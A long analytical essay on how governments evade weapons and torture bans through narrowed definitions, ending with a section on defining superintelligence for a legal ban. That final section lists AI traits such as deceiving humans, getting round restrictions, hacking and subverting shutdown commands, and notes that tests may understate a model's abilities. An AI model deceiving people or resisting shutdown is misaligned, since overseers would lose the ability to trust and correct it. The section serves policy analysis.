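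### Setting and design

Whether the rules allow tear gas depends on the setting, so a government that wants to get round them has to misdescribe the setting, for example by calling a civil war a police operation. This is easy enough in a theatre in Moscow or during an occupation, where soldiers do police work and fighters live among civilians, but close to impossible in a trench in eastern Ukraine. Outsiders can also check the relevant facts, such as where a grenade fell and who was in the dugout.

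Protocol III classifies a weapon by what its designer intended, perhaps decades before it was fired. An army can take advantage of this by saying truthfully that it fired a smoke shell, and the injuries the shell caused don't change that classification. The manufacturer and the army know most about the design, so the party under suspicion also holds the best evidence. Protocol III also has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's check on types and quantities, which would catch a stockpile of tear-gas howitzer shells.

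Neither treaty would be safer with the other's test. Every grenade made for the police would be legal in the trenches if the Chemical Weapons Convention considered only what a munition was primarily designed for, and Protocol III would still need some way to tell a firebomb from a flare if its test depended only on the setting. But the difference matters a great deal to an investigator. When inspectors found CS in the soil at Mariivka, they established something that Russia denies. If they found white phosphorus in a Lebanese garden, the Israeli army could accept the whole laboratory report and still say that it had fired no incendiary weapon.

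## How was torture redefined as enhanced interrogation?

Governments defended tear gas and white phosphorus by using exceptions in the treaties on chemical and incendiary weapons. The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, allows no exceptions, even for war, emergency or superior orders, so a government that wants to hurt prisoners for information has to argue that it is not torturing them. Lawyers at the US Department of Justice made that argument for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2002 by narrowing the definition of torture, and the name "enhanced interrogation" came later.

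### The treaty and the American statute

Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, officials commit torture when they intentionally inflict "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental" for a purpose such as getting information or a confession. The Convention treats "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" as a lesser wrong, which states must prevent but need not make a crime. Whether an interrogator risks prison can therefore depend on which category his methods fall into.

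The United States had narrowed the definition before the CIA held any al-Qaeda prisoners. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1990, it recorded its understanding that a torturer must "specifically" intend severe pain or suffering. It also limited mental suffering to "prolonged mental harm" with one of four causes:

- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain
- using or threatening to use drugs or other procedures meant to "disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality"
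- threatening imminent death
- threatening to do any of this to someone else

In 1994, Congress copied these limits into criminal law, in what is now the *Definitions* section of the United States Code (2003). The statute covers torture by officials outside the United States and carries up to 20 years in prison, or the death penalty if the victim dies. The Reagan administration had wanted an even narrower test that counted only "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics called this threshold too high, and the Senate did not adopt it.

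### The memos of August 2002

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the government on what the law allows. On 1 August 2002 its head, Jay Bybee, signed two memos on torture. *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), written mostly by his deputy John Yoo, interpreted the federal torture statute for the White House. *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) applied that interpretation to ten techniques the CIA wanted to use on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was an al-Qaeda leader.

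Bybee started with the word "severe", which the statute does not define. Using dictionaries, he took "severe" pain to mean pain that is hard to endure. He then turned to laws on health benefits, which use "severe pain" to describe a medical emergency. He concluded that pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

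This was a bad inference, because the health laws treat severe pain as a warning that a patient may lose an organ without prompt treatment, not as a measure of how much losing an organ hurts. Someone with appendicitis may be in agony while every organ still works, and kidneys can fail with little pain. Because Bybee set the threshold this high, most of the techniques on the CIA's list fell below it. He concluded that slapping a prisoner, pushing him into a flexible wall, shutting him in a small box and making him hold a tiring position caused discomfort or moderate pain at most.

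Justifying the waterboard took more argument. Interrogators would tie the prisoner to a sloping bench, put a cloth over his nose and mouth, and pour water on it for 20 to 40 seconds so that his body reacted as if he were drowning. The CIA said that this caused no physical harm. Bybee had already decided that "pain or suffering" was a single concept, so a procedure that caused no pain could not cause physical suffering either. He added that even if suffering counted separately, the waterboard was too brief to cause it.

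The remaining question was mental suffering. Bybee accepted that the waterboard "constitutes a threat of imminent death", one of the four causes of mental harm listed in the statute. But the statute also requires the harm to be prolonged, which he took to mean lasting months or years. On this reading, interrogators may make a prisoner feel that he is dying if he recovers sooner than that. The CIA had assured Bybee that American servicemen went through the same techniques in SERE, a course on resisting capture, without lasting damage. Of 26,829 Air Force students trained from 1992 to 2001, only 0.14 per cent had left for psychological reasons.

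The comparison was weak because trainees know that their instructors will not kill them and that the course will end. The official who supplied the Air Force figures also had no experience with the waterboard, which only the Navy still used in training.

Bybee's last step was to argue that an interrogator commits torture only if severe pain is his "precise objective", and that in theory even knowing he will cause it is not enough. He admitted that a jury would probably infer the intent anyway. But he said that an honest belief that no severe pain or lasting harm would follow was a complete defence, and that an interrogator could show such a belief by consulting experts, as the CIA had done. This step protected interrogators in case the earlier steps turned out to be wrong, but it did not clear any particular technique.

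Some of the advice was very precise. The CIA wanted to put an insect in the box with Abu Zubaydah, who seemed afraid of insects. Bybee allowed it as long as interrogators did not lead him to believe that its sting could kill him or cause severe pain. Bybee also allowed them to keep a prisoner awake for days, provided they stopped before the prisoner hallucinated.

Besides defining torture, Bybee argued in the first memo that the statute might be unconstitutional if it interfered with the president's conduct of the war, and that an interrogator might plead necessity as a defense.

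There are good reasons to doubt that this was an honest disagreement about a vague word. The office had told the CIA in July that its plan was lawful, and Bybee signed the full reasoning only afterwards. Both memos were secret. American courts had also been less forgiving of other governments. In 1996 a federal appeals court found that agents of the Marcos government in the Philippines had tortured a prisoner. They had beaten him, threatened him with death, isolated him for years, and at times covered his nose and mouth with a towel and poured water down his nostrils.

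### A milder definition with the same results

The first memo leaked to the press in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. Its replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), came out on 30 December. Daniel Levin wrote it for publication and began by calling torture "abhorrent". He rejected the first memo's comparison with organ failure and dropped its discussion of presidential power. He also ruled out good motives, such as protecting the country, as a defence for torture.

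| | Convention | US statute | August 2002 memo | December 2004 memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical pain** | "Severe" | "Severe" | Equal to the pain of organ failure or death | "Severe", but need not equal that of organ failure |
| **Physical suffering without pain** | "Pain or suffering" | "Pain or suffering" | Not a separate category | Counts if intense and lasting |
| **Mental suffering** | "Severe" | "Prolonged" harm from four causes | Harm lasting months or years | Lasting harm, with no fixed minimum |
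| **Intent** | Intentional | "Specifically intended" | Severe pain is the "precise objective" | No exact test |

Levin abandoned the office's argument for the CIA's techniques, but he added in a footnote that he had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think that any of their conclusions would change. The office therefore continued to approve the techniques.

In May 2005 his successor, Steven Bradbury, showed how the techniques could pass the new test. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (2005), he considered thirteen techniques one at a time and found only two difficult: prolonged sleep deprivation and the waterboard. He did not rely on presidential power or necessity, and he conceded that SERE trainees were in a very different position from prisoners.

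Bradbury accepted that physical suffering could be torture even without pain, but under Levin's test it had to be both intense and lasting. The CIA's rules limited each pouring of water to 40 seconds and the total to 12 minutes a day, on no more than five days in a month. The choking ended when the water stopped, so he thought it was too brief to be torture. He assumed, as Bybee had concluded, that the waterboard threatened imminent death, but CIA doctors told him to expect no prolonged mental harm. A companion memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to the Combined Use* (2005), cleared the use of several techniques together.

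Bybee had needed an extreme definition of torture to approve waterboarding. Bradbury approved it under a more reasonable definition by relying on time limits, medical supervision and the CIA's account of what happened in its cells, so his conclusions depended much more on whether that account was true.

### What the CIA told its overseers

The new name appeared gradually. In 2002 the CIA described its plan for Abu Zubaydah as an "increased pressure phase", and Bybee called the methods "techniques". By January 2003 the CIA director's guidelines for interrogators referred to "enhanced" techniques. When President George W. Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006, he called its methods "an alternative set of procedures" and said that the United States did not torture.

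In December 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the findings of its *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee counted 119 people held by the CIA, which had used enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them. Seven of the 39 produced no intelligence while in CIA custody. The committee also checked 20 prominent successes that the CIA credited to the techniques and found the claims wrong in fundamental respects.

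The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff found that the CIA's interrogations did not match several of the assumptions behind Bybee's approval. The CIA had told Bybee that interrogators would not repeat the techniques much, but they used them in combination for days or weeks. It had promised to look after Abu Zubaydah's bullet wound, but it told its own staff to put his interrogation ahead of his medical care, and the wound got worse. Bybee had allowed sleep deprivation only if it stopped short of causing hallucinations. At least five prisoners had disturbing hallucinations, and in at least two of those cases interrogators kept depriving them of sleep.

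The vocabulary probably made such departures harder to notice. Bybee described "walling" with a flexible wall and a rolled towel to protect the neck, and the waterboard with a canteen cup or a small watering can. The CIA's inspector general later found that interrogators had poured large volumes of water over prisoners' faces, and had done so far more often than the agency had first indicated. The procedure was still called "the waterboard", so an official who had read Bybee's description would have pictured the careful version on hearing the term. Internal CIA records described the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, as "a series of near drownings".

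Secrecy mattered more than vocabulary, because the CIA told most overseers nothing. Until September 2006 it told only the committee's chairman and vice chairman about the programme, and by then it had taken in 117 of the 119 prisoners. According to CIA records, nobody from the agency briefed Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006, after interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners subjected to them. But Bush wrote in his memoir that he had approved waterboarding himself. The CIA also gave journalists inaccurate information about the programme's success. In 2005 one senior officer told a colleague that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered".

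The CIA admitted "some flaws" in what it had said about the techniques' effectiveness. It maintained that it had accurately portrayed "the overall nature and value of the program", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). The committee's Republicans agreed with the CIA and called the investigation biased. Current and former officials told Time that the programme had produced much of the intelligence used against al-Qaeda's leaders.

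The investigators did not interview CIA officials, partly because many of them faced a criminal inquiry at the time. This leaves room for argument about how useful a particular interrogation was. But the investigators read more than six million pages of the agency's records, and the CIA's general defence does not explain why those records differ so much from what it told the Justice Department.

### Did the new name work?

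The narrow definition of torture protected the interrogators from prosecution. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had followed its legal advice in good faith. A prosecutor looked into cases in which interrogators might have gone beyond that advice, and closed the last of them in 2012 without charges. The phrase "enhanced interrogation" was useful, if at all, with the press and the public, and the legal protection did not depend on anyone finding it convincing.

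The best-known evidence about the press comes from *Torture at Times*, a 2010 study by Neal Desai and other Harvard students. They counted the articles in the four highest-circulation American newspapers that called waterboarding torture or implied that it was. From the early 1930s until the CIA story broke in 2004, the *New York Times* did so in 44 of 54 articles and the *Los Angeles Times* in 26 of 27. From 2002 to 2008, the *New York Times* did so in 2 of 143 articles, the *Los Angeles Times* in 3 of 63, the *Wall Street Journal* in 1 of 63, and *USA Today* in none.

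The students also compared articles by which country was responsible for the waterboarding. The *New York Times* treated waterboarding as torture in 28 of 33 articles when another country was responsible, but in only 16 of 208 when the United States was. This comparison overlaps heavily with the first because most of the recent articles were about the CIA, so the counts are not enough to fully separate a change over time from reluctance to accuse one's own government.

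Many journalists wrote "harsh" or "brutal" interrogation, or simply "waterboarding", so the study does not show that they adopted the government's name. The *New York Times* replied that officials disputed the word "torture", so using it would have meant taking sides. If that was the reason, the government could get editors who wanted to look neutral to drop the word by continuing to insist that it was wrong, without persuading them that its own description was right. The study did not examine what readers concluded.

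In 2021, Alexander Walker and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published a series of experiments in *Cognition* with 1,906 American participants in total. Participants judged actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". They judged the same kind of action more favourably when they read the agreeable term. A detailed description of the action reduced this effect but did not remove it.

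Walker's team also found that people considered both kinds of wording largely truthful and trusted speakers who used them more than they trusted liars. A failed euphemism therefore probably damages a speaker's reputation for honesty less than an outright lie would.

Wording can affect penalties as well as opinions. In a 2010 study, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of the 2004 Super Bowl incident in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. One said that he tore her costume, and the other that the costume tore. People who read that he tore it wanted him to pay 53 per cent more, and the wording made a difference even to those who had watched the video. But the wording changed who seemed responsible and did not give the act a milder name, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of the term "enhanced interrogation".

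Both studies recorded what people thought just after reading a short text. A government has to keep using a euphemism for years while opponents repeat the old word and new details come out. The effect of detail in Walker's experiments suggests that the euphemism would become harder to sustain as the public learned more, but the experiments did not follow anyone over time. They also cannot show how much of the public's attitude to the CIA came from the name rather than from fear of another attack.

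The word "torture" later came back into use. In January 2009 President Barack Obama limited interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual, and that April he said he believed waterboarding was torture. In August 2014 he told reporters that "we tortured some folks". Within a week the *New York Times* announced that it would use "torture" whenever it knew for certain that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, said that because prosecutions now looked unlikely, the debate had moved from whether the methods met the legal definition to whether they had worked.

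The Senate committee was more cautious that December. Its first finding called the methods "enhanced interrogation techniques", as the CIA did. Its chairman, Dianne Feinstein, wrote in the study's foreword that the prisoners "were tortured" under any common meaning of the term, but she called this her personal conclusion.

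## Does evasion show that a taboo is weak?

Lawyers gave the CIA's interrogators the legal justification they wanted, and for years many American journalists avoided the word "torture". Scholars draw opposite conclusions from cases like this. *Realists*, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, conclude that the taboo gave way as soon as it conflicted with what a powerful government wanted. *Constructivists*, who think that shared ideas shape what states want, argue that a government that felt free to torture prisoners would not have tried so hard to call it something else.

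### The realist case

Most governments, most of the time, have no use for gas grenades or secret prisons, so their restraint is poor evidence for a taboo. Cases in which a government badly wanted to do the forbidden thing are more informative. American commanders wanted to use tear gas in Vietnam, Russian commanders wanted to use an anaesthetic in the Moscow theatre, and the CIA wanted to waterboard detainees after September 11. All of them went ahead, and each had a legal argument available.

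Realists doubt that calling restraint a taboo explains much. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, Tannenwald (2005) reports that traditional realists would find it hard to tell such a taboo from ordinary prudence. They would expect any tradition of restraint to suit the most powerful states.

The incentives for renaming support the view that evasion shows a taboo is weak. An actor that would lose enough by giving up a tabooed activity will rename it instead, however great the possible disgrace. Powerful governments can do this more easily because they can withstand more shame and have more allies willing to repeat their wording. On this reasoning, the taboo restrains only weak actors and those with little to gain from breaking it.

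A taboo that officials evade may also do harm. If a government tortured openly, its parliament could debate, limit or ban the practice, but the CIA's secrecy prevented that. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued in 2002 that American officials would torture in an extreme emergency whatever the law said, so judges should have to sign a warrant for it. One can reject his proposal and still accept that a ban that officials evade in secret may protect prisoners less than a rule they apply in public.

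Some scholars who do believe in norms are nearly as pessimistic. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the ban on torture was weakening in the United States. Even when a norm's defenders regain support, McKeown wrote, norms "always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged", a passage that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) quote in *Things We Lost in the Fire*. The campaign against landmines had turned a security question into a humanitarian one, and McKeown saw the Bush administration as doing the reverse with torture. American opinion did move towards accepting torture after 2001. But a reviewer in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) wanted evidence about the direction of cause and effect, and fear of another attack could explain both the government's arguments and the public's tolerance.

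### The constructivist case

For Tannenwald, a taboo is a belief about behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. The most obvious evidence for one is therefore what people say in opinion polls, in diplomats' speeches and in leaders' private worries. Treaties and changes of military policy provide further evidence. Richard Price, who published a history of the chemical weapons taboo in 1997, also looks at how governments explain their violations. Governments that deny or excuse what they did expect to suffer for it, so their evasion doesn't show that the taboo is weak.

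The nuclear case also counts against the idea that taboos simply serve the strong. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. The taboo grew anyway, because a popular movement, states without the bomb and the United Nations promoted it while the US government resisted any ban on use. Tannenwald adds that each new treaty created another forum in which a leader who used the bomb would have to defend the decision. The need to justify using the bomb is then itself a deterrent, and it grows stronger with each agreement.

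*New Model of "Taboo"* (2022) argues that judging a taboo only by whether people obey it sets unrealistic expectations, and proposes a model based partly on disgust and stigma. The point about measurement is fair, but if constructivists treat both obedience and guilty excuses as evidence that a taboo is strong, it is hard to see what would show that it is weak.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as the people it addresses still describe violations as violations and compliance stays fairly high. It is eroding when violations spread and nobody calls them violations any more. This standard is usable, and it is stricter about evasion than constructivists sometimes are, because a euphemism is meant to stop people from describing the conduct as a violation. When the *New York Times* almost entirely stopped treating waterboarding as torture, the norm was arguably eroding in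 that newspaper, even if the government's excuses showed that it feared disgrace.

### What accused governments say

*Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (Dixon, 2017) studies governments that use the content of a norm to defend themselves against accusations of breaking it. Dixon calls this *rhetorical adaptation* and divides it into norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signalling. The types range from ignoring the norm to professing commitment to it without changing anything. Norm interpretation is the closest to narrowing. The main case is Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide, which officials have revised repeatedly over six decades. In 2014 the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, issued a message about "the events of 1915".

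Turkey's revisions to its official story are evidence for both sides. Officials would not have needed to keep adjusting the story if nobody had cared about genocide. But over sixty years the norm against genocide changed only the wording, which is a small effect.

Kim (2024), in *The rhetoric of norm evasion and its social psychological underpinnings*, asked why governments bother. Kim coded 338 documents from 1992 to 2021 that set out Japan's position on the "comfort women", a euphemism for the women mobilised to provide sexual services to Japanese troops between 1932 and 1945. Japanese officials relied on five arguments:

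- Japan had acted legally.
- The treaties that critics cited did not apply.
- The norms that critics cited did not apply either.
- The facts or terms were open to doubt, or the answer was simply vague.
- There were pledges not to disparage Japan over the issue.

Kim explains these arguments through research on how people react when someone accuses their group of a crime. People take part of their self-respect from belonging to a nation, so the accusation threatens them personally, even if they were born long afterwards. Many find it easier to reinterpret the events than to think less of their nation. Japan made large concessions in 1995 and 2015, but they came with a domestic backlash, and Kim thinks the evasive arguments helped lead to active efforts to make people forget the events.

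If Kim is right, the stigma was strong enough to hurt, and the hurt made people defend the conduct, a possibility both camps have missed. Outsiders who respond by shaming harder may then get more evasion. The evidence for this motive is indirect, though, because the documents record what officials said, and Kim infers why they said it from psychological studies of other groups.

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) describes three other ways a shamed state can respond. In *stigma recognition*, the state accepts the judgment and tries to reform, as West Germany eventually did over Nazism. In *stigma rejection*, it agrees that the conduct is shameful but denies being that kind of state. Adler-Nissen's example is Austria. In *counter-stigmatisation*, it takes pride in the stigma, as Cuba has done. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and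 the West, adds "stigma evasion" as a fourth strategy.

President Bush's claim that the United States did not torture is stigma rejection, because it presupposes that torture is disgraceful. Donald Trump's promise during the 2016 campaign to "bring back a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding" is much closer to counter-stigmatisation. It threatens the taboo more directly, since Trump was inviting his audience to stop being ashamed of torture. But Adler-Nissen concedes to the realists that very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming altogether.

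### Whether a norm applies and whether it is right

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over how a rule applies usually have the opposite effect from disputes over whether it is valid. An ambulance driver who says that the speed limit does not cover ambulances is disputing its application, while one who says that there should be no speed limits is disputing its validity. Arguments about application are normal because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and settling them makes the rule more precise. Arguments about validity challenge the sense of obligation behind the rule. If enough people come to share the doubt, they stop condemning violations, and the norm decays.

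Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, give the example of generic drugs for AIDS. Most of the challengers accepted that patents could cover medicines but argued for wider exemptions in a health crisis, and the accepted reading of the patent rules changed to allow more local production and imports. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, the whaling norm weakened when the dispute moved from how to apply the moratorium to whether there should be one.

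The claim matters here because definitional evasion looks like a dispute about application. An official who says that a shell is a smoke shell, or that a technique falls short of torture, is not disputing the ban itself. If the claim holds, such arguments should do little lasting damage, and they may even help by provoking a clearer rule. But disputes about application can also erode a norm if they never end, because people lose track of what it requires, and an attack on a norm's validity can strengthen it if enough people defend it.

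A harder problem arises when a lawyer disguises a challenge to a norm's validity as a dispute over its application. The August 2002 memos dealt mostly with what counts as torture, but they also suggested that the president could override a ban that allows no exceptions. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) calls this *covert validity contestation* because the government attacked the core of the norm while claiming to respect it. An earlier scholar had concluded from the same conduct that the United States disputed only the norm's content and practice, not its validity.

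### Later tests

Deitelhoff, Zimmermann and three colleagues tested the claim on six disputes in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). The four recent disputes concerned torture, whaling, the duty to prosecute atrocities through the International Criminal Court, and the "responsibility to protect" populations from mass atrocities. The two historical ones concerned privateering and the slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity, and held when challengers disputed only their application and the dispute did not become permanent. In the recent cases, a sense that international institutions were unfair turned disputes over application into disputes over validity. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead, as realists would expect.

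In *Contestation from within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) then compared two of these disputes more closely. African governments at first objected only to how the International Criminal Court was handling Sudan and Kenya. In 2008 the African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the investigation of Sudan's president, but the Council only took note of the request. The complaints spread and became attacks on the court as a colonial instrument. In 2016 the African Union called on its members to leave the court, and Burundi did so in 2017.

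The American challenge to the taboo on torture grew from 2002 to 2006 but had almost disappeared by 2008, and few other governments had taken it up. In 2006 US officials defended their position before the UN Committee against Torture, a body of experts that questions every member state on the same terms. The committee rejected their arguments and told the United States to give up waterboarding and several other methods. Lesch and colleagues think that the committee's even-handed procedure helped to end the challenge. They accept that other pressures contributed. By then the programme was public, allies were complaining, and some officials inside the agencies doubted that the techniques worked. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these causes.

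Schmidt and Sikkink are not part of the team, though they wrote for a collection that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann framed. They looked for damage to the norm around the world and found it only in some places. No state left the torture treaties, and more than forty joined the UN convention after 2000. Ten of these used a clause that let them refuse to recognise the committee's competence, a higher share than before, and four rejected the convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law. But twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty, and such objections had been rare before.

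The damage appeared among the CIA's partners. About forty foreign governments had helped with the secret prisons and transfers, and they seem to have abused human rights more afterwards, especially where domestic legal institutions were weak. *Partners in Crime*, by Schmidt and Sikkink, had also examined the programme's effect on other states' human rights practices. The link is only suggestive, because governments willing to run a secret prison for the CIA may already have been becoming more abusive.

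These results support a weaker claim than the original one. If the torture memos were an attack on validity, the most powerful state in the world attacked a norm's core for several years and the norm survived in most places. The team can reasonably reply that an attack has to spread before it does general harm, but then much of the explanation depends on whether others copy the argument rather than on what kind of argument it is. Scholars also need to classify a dispute before they know how it turned out. If they decide only afterwards that it was really about validity, no outcome could count against the theory.

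### Four observable differences

The two camps do expect different things to happen after an evasion:

- **The conduct.** If the taboo has force, the evader should do less of the thing, or do it in fewer places. On the realist view, the conduct should continue until it stops being useful.
- **The cost.** Constructivists expect evasion to be expensive in secrecy, legal work and lost goodwill. Realists expect these costs to be trivial beside the stakes.
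- **The excuse.** If realists are right, a successful excuse is a precedent, and other governments should adopt it. If constructivists are right, they should mostly reject it.
- **The gap.** Constructivists expect the argument to end in a clearer rule. Realists expect powerful states to allow that only once they no longer need the gap.

| | Did the conduct shrink? | Did it cost more? | Did others copy the excuse? | Did the gap close? |
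|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tear gas in war** | Mixed: the US gave up most battlefield uses in 1975, but there is strong evidence of Russian use in Ukraine | Yes: presidential approval for American troops, inquiries and denials for Russia | Partly: Britain also exempted CS, but Russia has not relied on the police argument in Ukraine | Mostly, through the 1993 treaty and the 2021 decision |
| **White phosphorus** | Unclear: Israel restricted it in 2013, but it burst over Lebanese homes after October 2023 | A little, mainly in bad publicity | Similar excuses recurred, though the treaty's own wording invites them | No |
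| **Interrogation** | Yes: the CIA's programme ended | Yes, but no charges for following the legal advice | Rarely, though some partner governments became more abusive | Partly |

The history of tear gas supports more than one answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention closed a gap in the rules while many American senators still wanted it open, which favours the constructivists. But President Ford gave up most battlefield uses of tear gas in April 1975, about three weeks before Saigon fell, when the United States had little further need for them. And although closing the gap made the rule clearer, soldiers still broke it by using gas in the trenches in Ukraine.

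White phosphorus is the realists' strongest example. The excuse has worked for two decades, criticism has brought only partial restrictions, and the definition in Protocol III is unchanged. A constructivist could answer that white phosphorus was never taboo as poison gas is, since armies may lawfully use it for many purposes. But American and Israeli spokesmen both made inaccurate denials at first, which suggests that they expected its use to bring disgrace.

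The history of interrogation mostly fits what constructivists predict. After its criticism, the committee issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban is absolute. Lesch traces this comment to earlier disputes over both Israeli and American methods. The comment does not bind governments, and the United States disputed the committee's authority to issue it. In 2015 Congress restricted all American agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, but the narrow definition of torture remains in the criminal statute. The Trump administration later drafted an order to bring back the Bush-era policies but had not put any of them into practice by the time Schmidt and Sikkink wrote. A realist would reply that no attack on the scale of September 11 had tested the new limits.

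All three cases also became public. A fully successful evasion would leave no leaked memo or laboratory report, so the known cases probably make taboos look stronger than they are. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's argument also depends on exposure, because a dispute can clarify a norm only if the other side learns of the evasion. The first torture memo did not survive becoming public, while the secret opinions of 2005 stood until Obama took office.

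## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to ban it?

Inspectors could look for CS in the soil at Mariivka because CS is a single molecule whose structure is the same before and after someone throws the grenade. Superintelligence, by contrast, is a level of ability, and a developer may not find out that a system has reached it until after building the system.

Developers can forecast roughly how well a model will predict text before they train it. They are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have, and users sometimes discover new ones months after release by giving the model better tools or instructions. A low test score may understate what a model can do, because it reflects only what the testers managed to get out of it.

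The developer's purpose does not help much either. The Chemical Weapons Convention can classify chlorine by purpose because a waterworks and a mortar crew need it in different containers and quantities. But a company that wants superintelligence and one that wants an excellent programming assistant would buy the same chips and run much the same training for a long time. Either could truthfully say it was building a programming assistant.

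A ban therefore needs to rest on something outsiders can observe. Drafters have tried basing bans on the finished system's abilities, traits that might come before superintelligence, the amount of computing used in training, and the research involved in developing it.

### Definitions by ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the first careful definitions in 1997. As quoted on the online forum LessWrong, it describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific work, social skills and wisdom. Bostrom wanted to discuss what such a mind might do, so he didn't need to specify exactly how much smarter it would be.

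The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a similar standard. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. According to the passage reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate American bill, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

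These definitions are so demanding that a system can easily fall outside them. A system could outperform every living scientist and still not qualify because it was bad at comforting people or running a meeting. A company that wanted to keep building could deliberately leave such a weakness in place, for example by withholding training data on law and medicine, and add the data later. Until then, it could truthfully say that its system did not meet the definition.

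Lawyers have a more basic objection to defining a ban by its outcome. People must be able to know what a law prohibits before they act. If a ban covers only a machine that can outwit or destroy humanity, a violation can be proved only once the harm occurs, and by then there may be no court able to act. Traffic law avoids the same problem by setting a blood alcohol limit, so that police can stop a drunk driver who has not yet hit anyone. On this view, people who want a ban should be able to say which thresholds and early abilities they would prohibit.

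The objection does little to weaken the *Statement*, a one-sentence public appeal that was never going to be enforced in court, but it matters much more for a bill that would send people to prison.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

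The first half of the definition is much broader than Bostrom's. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it applies to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" is a lower bar than Bostrom's "practically every field", and "human" is a lower bar than "the best human brains", unless a court decides that those two mean the same thing. Which humans the system is compared with could decide whether an engineer goes to prison. Today's chatbots already outperform an average adult on many written tasks, including most university exams, but the bar is far higher if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field.

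The sponsors had announced a broader version three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Without the word "match", the first half of the definition excludes systems that only equal people, which many companies say they are building when they talk about artificial general intelligence. The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. That phrase would deal with the company that leaves out law and medicine on purpose, though people would then argue about what counts as easy.

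The second half of the definition drops the comparison with people and is only about danger. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is very hard to test. Evaluators can check whether a model can steal a password or explain one step in making a toxin, but they can't test a whole catastrophe. They would have to infer from these smaller tests whether the model could cause one, and experts would disagree.

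The answer would also depend on things outside the machine. Suppose a model could shut down most of the world's power grids in 2026, but by 2030 grid operators have repaired the flaws it would have used. The unchanged model may no longer be superintelligence in law. The September summary made this half broader still by including systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining the U.S. government", which a clever propaganda program might arguably do.

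*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents a British bill, alongside the American one, as an attempt to outlaw superintelligent AI. If the two countries define it differently in their bans, a company can do its training in the country with the narrower definition, so each country's wording will matter to drafters in the other.

### Precursor traits

The sponsors did not rely on the two main definitions alone. Their bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to:

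- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions and hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, they also singled out systems that can subvert shutdown commands (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

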